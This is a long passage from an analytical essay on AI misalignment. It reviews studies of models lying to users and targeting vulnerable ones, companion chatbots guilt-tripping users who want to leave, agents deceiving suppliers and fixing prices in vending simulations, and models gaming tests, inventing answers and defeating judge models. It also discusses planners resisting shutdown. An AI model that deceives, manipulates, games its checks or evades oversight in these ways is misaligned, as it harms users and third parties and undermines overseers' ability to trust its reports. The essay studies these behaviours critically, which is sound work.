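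Nobody has built either machine. Byrnes also restricts his argument to systems that choose their actions mainly through reinforcement learning and search. He thinks language models get most of their behaviour from imitating human writing, although he suspects that reinforcement learning makes them somewhat more ruthless. Researchers can test that suspicion by training a language model on approval and seeing what it learns.

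### What models learn from an approving audience

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, did this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developers had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model towards replies that got a thumbs-up and away from those that got a thumbs-down. They repeated this until user satisfaction stopped rising.

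In one setting, a user asked the model to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool failed. The user could not see the failure and tended to give bad feedback when told about it. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it tried to dissuade the user instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

In a therapy-like setting, users said they badly wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing, and gave good ratings to replies that supported them. The model learned to encourage them. With users who were only wondering whether to try something like smoking, it learned to leave out the bad consequences. When users asked about politics, it learned to agree with them, however extreme their opinions.

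These results are less surprising than they sound, because the researchers set up the simulated users to reward bad behaviour. They acknowledge that the setting about trying something harmful was unrealistic. A second version of the therapy experiment is harder to dismiss. Only 2% of its users rated harmful encouragement highly, and their descriptions hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to identify these users and give them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else suitable advice. This earned more reward than encouraging everyone, because the other 98% would have rated the same replies poorly.

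An average over all users would hide such behaviour, and standard tests also failed to detect it. The model trained with 2% vulnerable users looked no worse than the original on benchmarks for toxicity and for *sycophancy* (telling people what they want to hear).

To prevent the problem, the researchers then mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to three-quarters of the total. This improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harm. They also had another language model filter harmful conversations out of the training data, which often helped. In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which the filter was worse at catching. This shift is a small, real example of the pattern in Arbital's heroin story.

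When Williams and colleagues had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. In rare cases it stated a harmful aim without that justification. They warn that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, so the reasoning is weak evidence about motives either way.

The researchers found similar behaviour in other models with up to 27 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards. They did not test real users, partly for ethical reasons. For evidence from real people, they cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which models trained on human ratings learned to convince the raters that wrong answers were right.

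El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, made two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compete for an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, the model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people with different personalities commented on both and chose one. El and Zou trained the model on the version that the majority chose. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

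After training, the new model competed against the original on material it had not seen. Another language model, GPT-4o, checked each message for problems such as false claims, and human evaluators checked GPT-4o's accuracy. The results for the second method include these:

| Task and model | Share of contests won, in points above 50% | False or misleading messages before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
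| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou also looked for populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and for encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the posts. Misbehaviour rose in nine of the ten combinations of the two models and five kinds of problem, even though the models were told to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the article said at least 78.

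The paper's headline figures make the effects seem larger than the table does. The 188.6% increase in disinformation is a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts. In sales, about thirteen of Qwen's pitches in a set of 1,024 would be misleading, up from about nine. The abstract also pairs a 6.3-point gain in sales with a 14% rise in deception, but these come from different training methods.

El and Zou's interpretation, that the models gained popularity by becoming less honest, fits most of their data but not all of it. Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate, so a model can win more approval without becoming less honest. Qwen's pitches became more misleading but won hardly any more contests, so its false claims may not have been what the simulated buyers liked. The two extra deaths look more like careless exaggeration than a plan to deceive.

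The researchers also showed pairs of Llama's pitches to people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). So the training did make the pitches more persuasive to humans. The test did not compare true pitches with false ones, so we can't tell whether the false claims contributed.

### Keeping someone who wants to leave

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends or partners, and most earn more when customers stay longer. The companies can see how much time people spend in the app, and might hope this means that people enjoy it. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what happens when a user says goodbye.

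The researchers tested six popular apps with 200 conversations each. A language model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot and then said something like "I think I'll log off now." Two of the researchers classified the chatbot's answer. In five of the apps, 374 of the 1,000 answers were emotionally manipulative. The rates were 13.5% for Chai, 26.5% for Character.ai, 31% for Replika, 57% for Talkie and 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, gave no manipulative answers.

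About a third of the manipulative answers suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Others implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, hinted that the user would miss something, or demanded a response. In about 13%, the chatbot described itself as physically holding the user back. This imitates an attack on someone's ability to refuse, though the user could still close the app.

To find out whether such answers work, the researchers had 1,161 people talk to a chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then send it a goodbye. Jessie gave either an ordinary farewell or one of five manipulative answers copied from the apps. After the ordinary farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. When Jessie said it wanted to tell them one more thing, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The claim that Jessie existed only for them was the least effective of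 the five, but it still kept people for 42 seconds.

Curiosity explained why people stayed when Jessie promised one more thing, and anger helped to explain the extra messages after all five replies. Enjoyment and guilt explained none of the increase. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing. About three-quarters of these people said again that they wanted to leave, and many were simply being polite. One person answered the restraint message with "Are you threatening me?", which would count as a success under an objective that counts messages.

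Keeping people talking this way may not even help the company. In a further experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that the tactics that kept people talking also made them more inclined to stop using the app and to speak badly of it.

The study does not show why the apps behave this way. The companies may have trained or instructed their models to hold people's attention. But for several apps, the researchers chose popular characters, and a character written as a jealous lover might cling to people even if the company had not optimised for time in the app. Flourish did not behave this way, which suggests that an app's purpose affects its behaviour, although one such app is weak evidence.

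### Getting a better price

In the feedback experiments and the companion apps, the people affected were the users themselves. The brother, by contrast, has asked for nothing and may not know that an assistant is involved. Andon Labs, which tests how AI agents run businesses, puts simulated suppliers, customers and rivals in roughly the same position. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year and is scored on how much money is in the bank at the end. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location.

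The newest results, in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), cover one model each from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. All three deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. Grok 4.7 had a written policy of not telling suppliers when they sent the same order twice.

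Earlier models told similar lies. Claude World, a third-party site, reports that Opus 4.6 got a 40% price cut by telling a supplier that it ordered exclusively from them, at more than 500 units a month, when it had also been buying elsewhere. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 invented competitors' quotes. Opus 5 also paid customers a total of only $8.54 in refunds over six Arena runs.

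Some models' plans limited other people's options. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, leaving customers with no cheaper machine to use. It also sent its rivals to expensive suppliers and later denied it. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes another Anthropic model's plan to supply a competitor with stock and lock him into "a dependent relationship". In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8.

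It is not clear that dishonesty increases earnings in these simulations. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model behaved much better than its predecessors and earned less, which suggests that honesty reduced its earnings. But Fable 5 lied and fixed prices and still made less than the older Opus 4.7. In the September tests, where every model deceived its suppliers, average final balances ranged from $9,235 for Opus 5.5 to $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol. Differences in general business ability could easily affect earnings more than lying does.

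It is also unclear what the models were doing when they lied. Futurism's headline indicates that they were told to maximise profits at all costs, and a model might reasonably take that as permission to compete aggressively in a game. People generally accept bluffing in a board game about diplomacy. The simulated suppliers were sometimes dishonest too, and Futurism reports that GPT-5.1 did poorly partly because it trusted them too much.

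Fable 5 knew that it was in a simulation, and it reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". But the simulation was not its only excuse. It wrote that price-fixing was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", yet later in the same run it considered a price-fixing deal that could pass as "market stabilization". It refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. The company speculates that the model drew the line according to how easily someone could detect the offence rather than how much harm it would do.

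These tests make it plausible that an assistant told only to get a result will lie to a third party, and the published excerpts give commercial reasons for lying, such as better margins. The tests are weaker evidence about the woman's request, because businesses expect some bluffing over prices, and nobody in a vending simulation asks a model to mend a friendship or win back a relative. A model trained on a great deal of writing about families may well recognise that a sister would not want her brother deceived, even if it would invent a price quote for crisps.

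## Why understanding the request may not be enough

A natural objection to stories about literal-minded machines is that an AI clever enough to carry out a really harmful plan would also know that nobody wanted it. To choose the right threat, the assistant would have to predict what frightens one particular man, whether he would call the police and how long he would take to answer. A system that can do this can presumably also predict that his sister would be appalled.

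The objection depends on whether a system that knows what a person wants will use that knowledge when it chooses a plan. A system *understands* a request if it can predict which plans the person would accept. It is *guided* by that understanding if those predictions affect which plan it picks. A system could predict that the person would reject a plan and still pick it.

### Loosemore's contradiction

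Richard Loosemore develops the objection at length in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014). The nanny is a machine programmed to maximise human pleasure, which it does by putting everyone on a dopamine drip. Loosemore finds the story glaringly inconsistent, because the machine is supposed to be too intelligent for anyone to stop, yet it believes that kindness to people might mean violently forcing something on them. He argues that we would question the sanity of a person who proposed this.

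Loosemore traces the inconsistency to an assumption he calls the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". A system that follows the doctrine treats its conclusions as final, even when people show it good evidence that its reasoning is wrong. But an intelligent machine would know that its abstract concepts are imprecise, that its probabilities contain errors and that it has to cut its searches short. Loosemore imagines the programmers telling the nanny that a design error has put it in conflict with their intentions, which is the sort of error it knows it can make. The story works only if the nanny answers "I don't care." Loosemore thinks no coherent intelligence could tolerate that contradiction, and he predicts that the machine would redesign itself to remove it.

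He also thinks the stories assume one kind of design, in which a system reasons in explicit propositions and ranks states of the world with a utility function. In the design he prefers, *swarm relaxation*, many simple elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as they can, and no single statement of the goal determines everything. He points out that nobody has built a machine of the first kind with human-level general ability, while about seven billion people already work in the second way.

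Loosemore suggests adding *checking code*, a separate part of the program that compares what the machine is about to do with what the programmers say they meant. Yudkowsky had considered this and worried that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains until they were satisfied. Loosemore asks why a machine that must check before acting would rewire anyone's brain without checking first.

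Whether the check works depends on how the programmers build it. If their approval adds to the machine's score, any plan that produces approval counts as a good one, including surgery on the programmers' brains. If the machine cannot act until they approve, it needs their approval for the surgery too, and they will refuse. The second version is much safer, but it relies on the machine describing its plans accurately. For example, an assistant could check with the woman by asking "May I send your brother a message about your mother?" and not mention the invented hospital.

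### Bensinger's reply

Rob Bensinger, a writer on AI risk, answered an earlier version of Loosemore's argument in 2013. He imagined a man who asks a superintelligence to fulfil his values and ends up in a heap of ashes. The man wonders whether the machine was too stupid to understand him, too weak to do what he asked, or hated him. But a superintelligence would be neither stupid nor weak, and nobody designed this one to hate. Bensinger's explanation is that the machine knew what the man meant and did not care.

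A commenter in the online discussion *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* describes Yudkowsky's view the same way. The machine understands the protests about the drip and realises that its programmers now think the goal was a mistake, but it carries on because nobody programmed it to want what they want.

The four invented plans for getting a reply show how this could happen. Suppose the assistant can predict V, the sister's own score for each plan, without error, so it knows she would give mediation 4.0 and the threat −30.5. If it picks the plan with the highest chance of a reply, it still chooses the threat, because that rule doesn't use V. If it considered only plans with a V above zero and picked the one most likely to get a reply, it would choose mediation with the same predictions.

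This answers the charge of contradiction. A machine that allows for error in its beliefs has a reason to recheck them, including the belief that a drip produces more pleasure than a good conversation. The programmers' protest is evidence that they dislike the drip, but not that it fails to produce pleasure, and the machine ranks plans by pleasure. Similarly, people who learn that sexual desire evolved because it led to children do not usually give up contraception. Loosemore's seven billion examples also include blackmailers, who go ahead even though they know their victims object.

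Loosemore has a better argument about design. His defenders ask why anyone would keep a machine's goals separate from everything it learns, when it would be easier to let the machine use the same knowledge to interpret its goals and to pursue them. Bensinger assumes that programmers start with a simple "seed" AI, which then improves itself. He answers that they have to write the seed's objective before it can understand them, so they cannot ask the finished superintelligence what to write.

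Programmers could try adding an instruction such as "once you understand what we really want, adopt that as your goal". But they would have to write this in code too, and the code would have to identify "what we really want" for a machine that doesn't yet know. If the description is slightly off, the machine will change itself to pursue the wrong goal. Bensinger agrees that code that made a machine care about its programmers' real intentions would solve the problem, but he argues that somebody has to find that code and that the machine's intelligence alone will not produce it.

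### Rewards written as code

Byrnes made a related argument in 2026 about reinforcement learning and search. A reward function ultimately has to be code, and computers execute code as written. He invites readers to go through the algorithms in an AI textbook and see that no step depends on what the programmer had in mind.

One of his examples is a graduate student's program for playing five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an infinitely large board. The student used an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps the players that win and varies them. It produced a player that won by default because it requested moves so far away that the opposing program crashed. This player almost certainly had no concept of a fair game. But if a player that did had been selected only for winning, that knowledge would have given it no reason to stop.

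Understanding could even make matters worse. Byrnes argues that a capable planner will foresee that people may switch it off when they see what it is doing, and will act to prevent this. He compares this precaution to taking an umbrella when it might rain. An assistant that understood the woman well would be able to identify which parts of its plan to hide from her, and it could hide them without any ill will towards her.

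Byrnes leaves present language models out of this argument too, since he thinks they mostly imitate people. If people mostly give sensible replies when someone asks for help with a family quarrel, a good imitator will too. Language models are therefore the best evidence against the argument.

### Language models as a counterexample

Bensinger's seed AI has a goal before it understands language, whereas language models learn language first. They learn to predict an enormous amount of text, which teaches them a lot about what people mean and what they object to, and developers then train them to carry out requests written in ordinary words. When a user asks for help getting a reply from her brother, a current model will usually suggest a kind message and leave out the hospital, although she said nothing about hospitals. Some critics of Bensinger's argument therefore say it applies only to machines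 with hand-written objectives.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) makes a similar case against fears of AI catastrophe. Thorstad starts from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's scenario of a superintelligent system that has to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives every living person tumours to run trials on them. He asked GPT-4o, which he calls far from the best model, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer with that sole aim. It listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone, its answer was no, because its purpose would be to save lives and relieve suffering.

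Thorstad concludes that we cannot simply assume a superintelligent agent would need its goals given as crude, hard-coded instructions. He also argues that an agent can have more than one goal. Money would help him achieve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law, which in terms of the four plans means he cares about something besides U.

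The cancer test is good evidence that GPT-4o understood the request. It is weaker evidence about what the model would do, because Thorstad asked his questions in an informal chat where nothing depended on the answers. The model had no laboratory, deadline or score. Thorstad's second question also named the harmful plan, so the model only had to recognise it as harmful. The first answer is more impressive, because the model left mass infection off its list without being prompted to.

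Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about AI forecasting, argued in 2023 that GPT-4 had already made part of the problem easier, because it could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as most people can, and anyone could ask for its judgement. He thought writers at MIRI had expected this to be much harder and should become somewhat more optimistic. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about good outcomes.

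In a May 2024 note rejecting a cruder criticism of his Outcome Pump essay, Yudkowsky added that the complexity of human values matters because of how much someone would have to get an AI to want, which is a separate matter from what a superintelligence could predict. The essay supports him on this, since he wrote there, years earlier, that the only safe genie is one that shares all the wisher's criteria of judgement. But that does not quite answer Barnett, who asked whether having a machine that can judge outcomes makes it easier to build one that wants the right things.

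The assistant probably does understand the request. A developer could have a language model read every message the assistant proposes to send and reject those that a sister would hate. Byrnes doubts that this check will hold up against a powerful optimiser, because a system trained to maximise a learned model's approval tends to find the strange cases in which the model is wrong. He cites a 2022 experiment in which researchers trained a program to play Go against KataGo, a superhuman Go program. The new program did not play well by ordinary standards, but it won more than 97% of its games by luring KataGo into serious blunders. Its training used less than 14% as much computing power as KataGo's.

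Suppose the judge wrongly passes one threatening message in 10,000. It will almost certainly reject a single threat, but if the assistant can try a million versions, about 100 will pass, and a search for approved messages will keep those. Loosemore has defended his own design by saying that thousands of constraints would have to fail independently before it did anything terrible. That is reassuring about accidents, but a search for approved plans tends to find those on which many constraints fail together. Limiting the number of attempts helps, as does using a judge more capable than the assistant, which one reader suggested to Byrnes. So the woman's assistant may be quite safe if a judge checks its messages, but a system trained against the same judge may not be.

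### Under pressure to finish a task

In June 2025 METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 had cheated on some of its software tasks by exploiting the way they were scored. When METR asked the model about this, it said that the cheating was not what users wanted. This comes close to Bensinger's genie, although a correct answer afterwards does not prove that the model had its users' wishes in view while it was working. (The UK's AI Security Institute has also reported a model that acted against its own stated judgement.)

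In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) looked for this kind of behaviour more systematically. They built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something unintended.

| Setting | Task | What counted as gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Help customers and give each a link for rating the service | Leaving out the link more often for angry customers than for friendly ones |
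| Data entry | Complete a set of tasks, one of which has an empty file | Inventing an answer for the missing task |
| Email assistant | Mark a user's emails "read" or "ignore" | Hiding a recommendation for a better email assistant |
| Sales | Record confirmed sales on the last day of the quarter | Reaching the quota by logging an invalid sale |
| Coding, easy and hard (two settings) | Write code that passes a set of tests | Passing a test that demands a wrong result |
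| Multiple choice, known scores | Answer a question after hearing which wrong answer will score best | Giving that answer |
| Multiple choice, actions | Choose between two actions | Choosing a harmful one that earns a high reward |

In the email setting, a model might ignore the recommendation just because it looks like an advertisement. So the researchers compared that email with one recommending a new assistant for the messaging program Slack, and counted only the difference.

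Every leading model gamed the task at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. In one data-entry run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found that an article it had to summarise was missing. It read the program that would check its work, which looked only at the format, and then made up a summary.

To see where the behaviour comes from, the researchers compared four pairs of publicly released models. The second model in each pair was the first with further reinforcement learning meant to improve its reasoning. This training increased gaming in every pair, by 32% to 170%. These are relative increases, so a 170% rise would raise a rate from 10% to 27%. On average, gaming roughly quadrupled in the coding settings and rose by 43% in the others. Some of the increase may reflect greater skill, because a few of the earlier models struggled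 to get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat.

If the models had only failed to think about what the user wanted, more thinking should have helped. In a further test, all six models gamed more often with high reasoning effort than with low, but the difference was within the margin of error for three of them, and each model improved with more effort in at least one setting. The two Claude models were as bad or worse with no reasoning at all. Longer reasoning therefore did not reliably make the models do what their users wanted, and it may have helped some of them find the exploit.

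The settings vary in how clearly they show what the person wants. An employer who asks for confirmed sales does not want invented ones. But a programmer who asks for code that passes a set of tests, one of which is faulty, has given conflicting instructions, and a model could reasonably follow the faulty test. Telling someone that a wrong answer will get the most points can also sound like a hint to give it. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some ambiguities, but point out that in most settings at least one model rarely gamed.

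Their tests of remedies help to show whether models were confused or disregarded the request. In the three settings where the task was impossible, the researchers told the models what to do if they got stuck, such as skipping the missing article. This greatly reduced gaming by models from OpenAI and xAI, but made no difference or slightly increased gaming by the others. It worked best in data entry, where gaming rates fell to 7% for Grok 4 and below 3% for every other model. Many of the invented answers therefore seem to have come from models that had no approved way to leave a task unfinished.

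The other remedy was to forbid the particular trick, for example by telling the model not to write code that recognises a test and returns the expected answer. Gaming fell for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which rarely did it to begin with. It almost disappeared in the sales setting but fell less in the coding settings. If a model stops gaming after reading the rule, it may have misunderstood the task before, or it may have understood but given the user's unstated wishes too little weight. A model that continues after reading the rule almost certainly knew what the user wanted, though it may not have seen that its own code broke the rule.

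The woman could use both remedies by telling the assistant that it is fine to come back without a reply, and that it must not lie or make threats. The researchers warn that the second will work less well in real use than in their tests, because they knew exactly which trick to forbid.

### Agents in small worlds

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) used simpler tasks in which they could measure the intended goal directly. They took small grid worlds that other researchers had designed to test AI safety and adapted them so that language models could play them as text. Each world has an observed reward, which the agent can see, and some also have a hidden reward that measures what the designer wants.

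In Boat Race, the designer wants the agent to go round a track, but the agent earns points by stepping onto arrow tiles in the right direction. GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped onto an arrow and back off. At one point it wrote in its reasoning that it had been going back and forth, but it continued. It got a hidden score of 12.7, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking drove laps and got 48.4, about the maximum.

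The prompts did not state the goal. They contained only the grid, the agent's identity and the possible moves. A model might infer that a track is for driving round, but this does not show that it knew the goal and disregarded it.

Çağatan and Zhao checked this by telling another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps. Its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0. They emphasise that it still did much worse than Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which didn't need the instruction, and conclude that vague prompts are not the main cause. That conclusion seems too quick, because the instruction made a very large difference. The model's observed reward also rose, from −19.9 to 6.8. Both scores were negative before the instruction, so the model was playing badly, not gaining reward by cheating. Lack of skill could explain much of the remaining gap between the two models.

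Good behaviour can also come from a misunderstanding. One world tests whether an agent avoids a tile that may shut it down. Qwen3-235B-Thinking did very well because it did not avoid the tile, but its reasoning shows that it mistook the tile for an object to collect. After the tile shut it down, the model concluded that it must have picked up the object.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train four smaller models directly on the observed reward. Before training, the models did poorly at everything and didn't show the kind of gap between observed and hidden reward that appeared later. In Boat Race, the two larger models ended with an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near zero. They had found the back-and-forth trick almost at once and never tried a lap, so training had no chance to reward one.

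Çağatan and Zhao tried several ways to keep the models from getting stuck this way. Giving credit for individual steps rather than whole attempts did not change the outcome. A prompt that told the model to question the obvious move delayed the unsafe strategy in another world but did not prevent it, and showing the model more of its own past moves did not help. They also rewarded randomness in the model's output, but a small bonus had almost no effect, and one ten times larger made the output incoherent.

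None of these remedies changed the reward. They might have worked if the models had needed only a push to find something better, but in these worlds the shortcut was rewarding enough that models adopted it whenever they found it. The equivalent for the woman's assistant would be to reward it for replies during training and rely on a reminder to think carefully to prevent threats.

### Goal misgeneralisation

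A system can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. For example, an assistant rewarded for its replies might learn to pursue politeness. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. When the researchers put it in places with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests.

Suppose a training level has two keys and ten chests. An agent that grabs every key does very well because each key will open a chest, so its performance doesn't show whether it values the keys or the chests. In a level with ten keys and two chests, eight of the keys are useless. An agent that values chests will stop after two keys, while one that values keys will try to collect all ten. Thorstad's other example is an agent that learned to cut down trees as fast as possible in places with many trees, and then destroyed the forest in places where it should have slowed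 down.

Developers can tell this from specification gaming by checking how the training reward would score the behaviour. Going back and forth in Boat Race earns a high reward, so the reward is wrong. Hoarding keys earns nothing, because the points are for chests. Correcting the reward would fix the first problem but not the second. To fix the second, developers need training levels in which the two goals lead to different actions.

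Byrnes points out that, in most versions of the kind of learning he discusses, even a correct penalty has no effect on a system's goals if it has never been applied. For example, a developer might include a huge penalty for threatening someone's relatives, but an assistant that never makes such a threat in training learns nothing from it. Byrnes adds that a sufficiently capable system might remove the penalty before it could ever take effect.

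Thorstad accepts that misgeneralisation happens but expects it to become less likely as systems train on a wider range of situations. He asked GPT-4o about collecting keys without opening chests, and it replied that this would be counterproductive because the points were for chests. A simple game-playing agent could not have given that answer. His argument about breadth is plausible, and he is right that none of the known examples is close to a system that would disempower humanity. But GPT-4o's answers about chests and cancer show that it could predict what people would want, which doesn't tell us what goal a model has learned from being rewarded thousands of times for finishing tasks.

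The increase in gaming after reasoning training might be an example. Developers had trained the later model in each of the four pairs on mathematics and coding problems, and on average these models cheated more in the non-coding settings too. If the mathematics and coding rewards were accurate, the models may have learned to aim for a passing score rather than to solve the problem, which would be misgeneralisation. If the rewards had loopholes, training may have rewarded the models for cheating. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right because they had no access to the leading models' training runs. The style of reasoning that such training produces might also be responsible.

 

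### Which failure it is

Loosemore's prediction that a clever machine will correct a bad goal on its own has little support. Being able to predict people's objections does not make a system act on them, and o3's answers to METR suggest that a model can predict them correctly and cheat anyway. The claim that advanced AI will misunderstand ordinary requests also has little support, and Bensinger and Yudkowsky never made it.

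Some AI systems fail because they don't understand the request, and others because they give it too little weight. The player that crashed its opponent and the agent that hoarded keys probably had no concept of what anyone wanted. Qwen3-235B-Instruct improved greatly once it had information about the purpose of Boat Race, so much of its trouble came from lacking that information. When a model is instructed not to write code for a faulty test but does so anyway, it more likely understood the instruction but gave it too little weight.

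Language models' understanding of a request does guide them much of the time. A plain prohibition almost ended the invented sales, which shows that what users say affects what the models do. Understanding is a less reliable guide when a limit is unstated or when the only way to succeed is to break it, and training that rewards finished tasks seems to make this worse. If the woman asked her assistant whether she would want her brother to believe that their mother was in hospital, it would almost certainly say no. It might still tell him so after a week of friendly messages had failed, and someone would have to watch it at work in that situation to find out.

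## Malice, anger and revenge compared with harm used as a means

Suppose the assistant sends friendly messages for a week, gets no answer, and then tells the brother that their mother is in hospital. If a person did this, most people would suspect spite, because someone ignored for a week is often angry, and angry people can be cruel. But a system that felt nothing about the silence might send the same message because the friendly ones had not worked. To tell these explanations apart, we need exact definitions and some idea of what the sender would have done in other circumstances.

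### The definitions

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Malice | Wanting another's harm for its own sake | Someone frightens the brother because they like him frightened |
| Anger | A state that a perceived wrong or an obstacle usually provokes, and that makes an attack more likely | His sister wants to shout at him for ignoring her |
| Revenge | Harming someone because of something they did | She tells his wife a secret because he ignored her |
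| Vendetta | A lasting aim to harm a particular party because of something that party did | She looks for ways to hurt him for years |
| Indifference | Giving another's harm no weight, for or against a plan | The assistant ignores his fear when it ranks messages |

Several of these can be true at once. Malice and revenge are aims, while anger is a state that can occur with or without either. A malicious person can be calm, and an angry person may only want the annoyance to stop. An indifferent system can cause harm both as a means, such as frightening the brother so that he answers, and as a side effect, such as waking his baby with repeated calls.

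If an agent uses the invented figures to score each of the four ways of getting a reply as 10 × chance of reply + m × harm, the difference between malice and indifference is the value of m. In the sister's own score, V, m is −1 because harm counts against a plan. For an indifferent agent, m is zero. For a malicious agent, m is above zero because it prefers the more harmful of two plans with the same chance of a reply.

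The agent picks the threat when m is zero or more, and even when m is −0.01, which means it cares very slightly about the brother. The threat alone therefore does not show whether its sender is malicious.

### Hostile and instrumental aggression

Psychologists have long made a similar distinction between kinds of human aggression. According to the review *Human Aggression* (Anderson and Bushman, 2002), they traditionally saw *hostile aggression* as an impulsive, angry reaction to provocation, with hurting the victim as its ultimate motive. They saw *instrumental aggression* as a premeditated way of getting something else, which needed no provocation.

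These features don't always go together. A man who spends a month planning how to humiliate a colleague who insulted him is reacting to a provocation and wants to hurt her, so his aggression is hostile. But careful planning is supposed to be a sign of instrumental aggression. In a 2001 paper, the same two psychologists asked whether it was time to abandon the division.

Their review replaces it with a distinction between an act's *proximate* (immediate) goal and its *ultimate* goal. Robbers and people who commit assault both have harming the victim as a proximate goal, but robbers mostly want profit, while the others mostly want the harm itself. An act can have both motives. A robber who wants the wallet but also enjoys the victim's fear has an m somewhat above zero.

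This revision makes it harder to judge from an AI's manner whether it is malicious, because malice depends on whether harm is one of its ultimate goals. A system with that goal could coldly plan a threat for a week, and an indifferent one could answer an insult with an immediate threat.

Anderson and Bushman also restrict "aggression" to acts that the attacker intends to be harmful and believes the victim wants to avoid. A dentist who hurts a patient is not being aggressive, and neither is a caller who accidentally wakes a baby. If software can have intentions, the threat to the brother would count as aggression.

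### Using someone and harming them in passing

Philosophers have discussed the difference between harm used as a means and harm caused as a side effect mostly in debates about the *doctrine of double effect*. According to this doctrine, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means. One standard example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* compares two bomber pilots. The terror bomber kills civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve. The tactical bomber attacks a military target, knowing that the same number of civilians will die. Many people think only the tactical bomber's attack could be justified.

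People can evade the doctrine by describing the means narrowly enough. Jonathan Bennett pointed out that the terror bomber needs the civilians only to seem dead until the war is over. Her plan would still have worked if they then came back to life, so perhaps she never intended their deaths. Philippa Foot imagined explorers in a flooding cave who use dynamite on a fat man stuck in its mouth and say they meant only to blow him into small pieces, not to kill him. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, warns that so narrow an idea of a means would make the traditional doctrine "limitlessly permissive". The assistant could use the same excuse, since it needs the brother to answer and its plan would still work if he somehow did so without being afraid.

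The philosopher Warren Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, tried to avoid this problem by looking at how an agent involves its victim. Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993) quote his definitions in *Quinn on Double Effect*. In *direct agency*, the agent deliberately involves someone in something to serve its purpose, and this involvement at least partly causes them harm. In *indirect agency*, the agent either doesn't intend to involve the victims in this way, or the involvement it intends doesn't contribute to their harm. The terror bomber deliberately involves the civilians, whatever she claims about their deaths, and the assistant deliberately involves the brother.

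Fischer and colleagues object that this definition covers too much. In their example, Jack wants Sam to leave the library so that he can ask Mary out without feeling awkward. Jack invents a story about music at a coffeehouse, Sam sets off in his car, and a drunk driver kills him. Jack deceived and used Sam, and Sam died as a result, so Jack meets the conditions for direct agency, even though he is obviously not much like the terror bomber.

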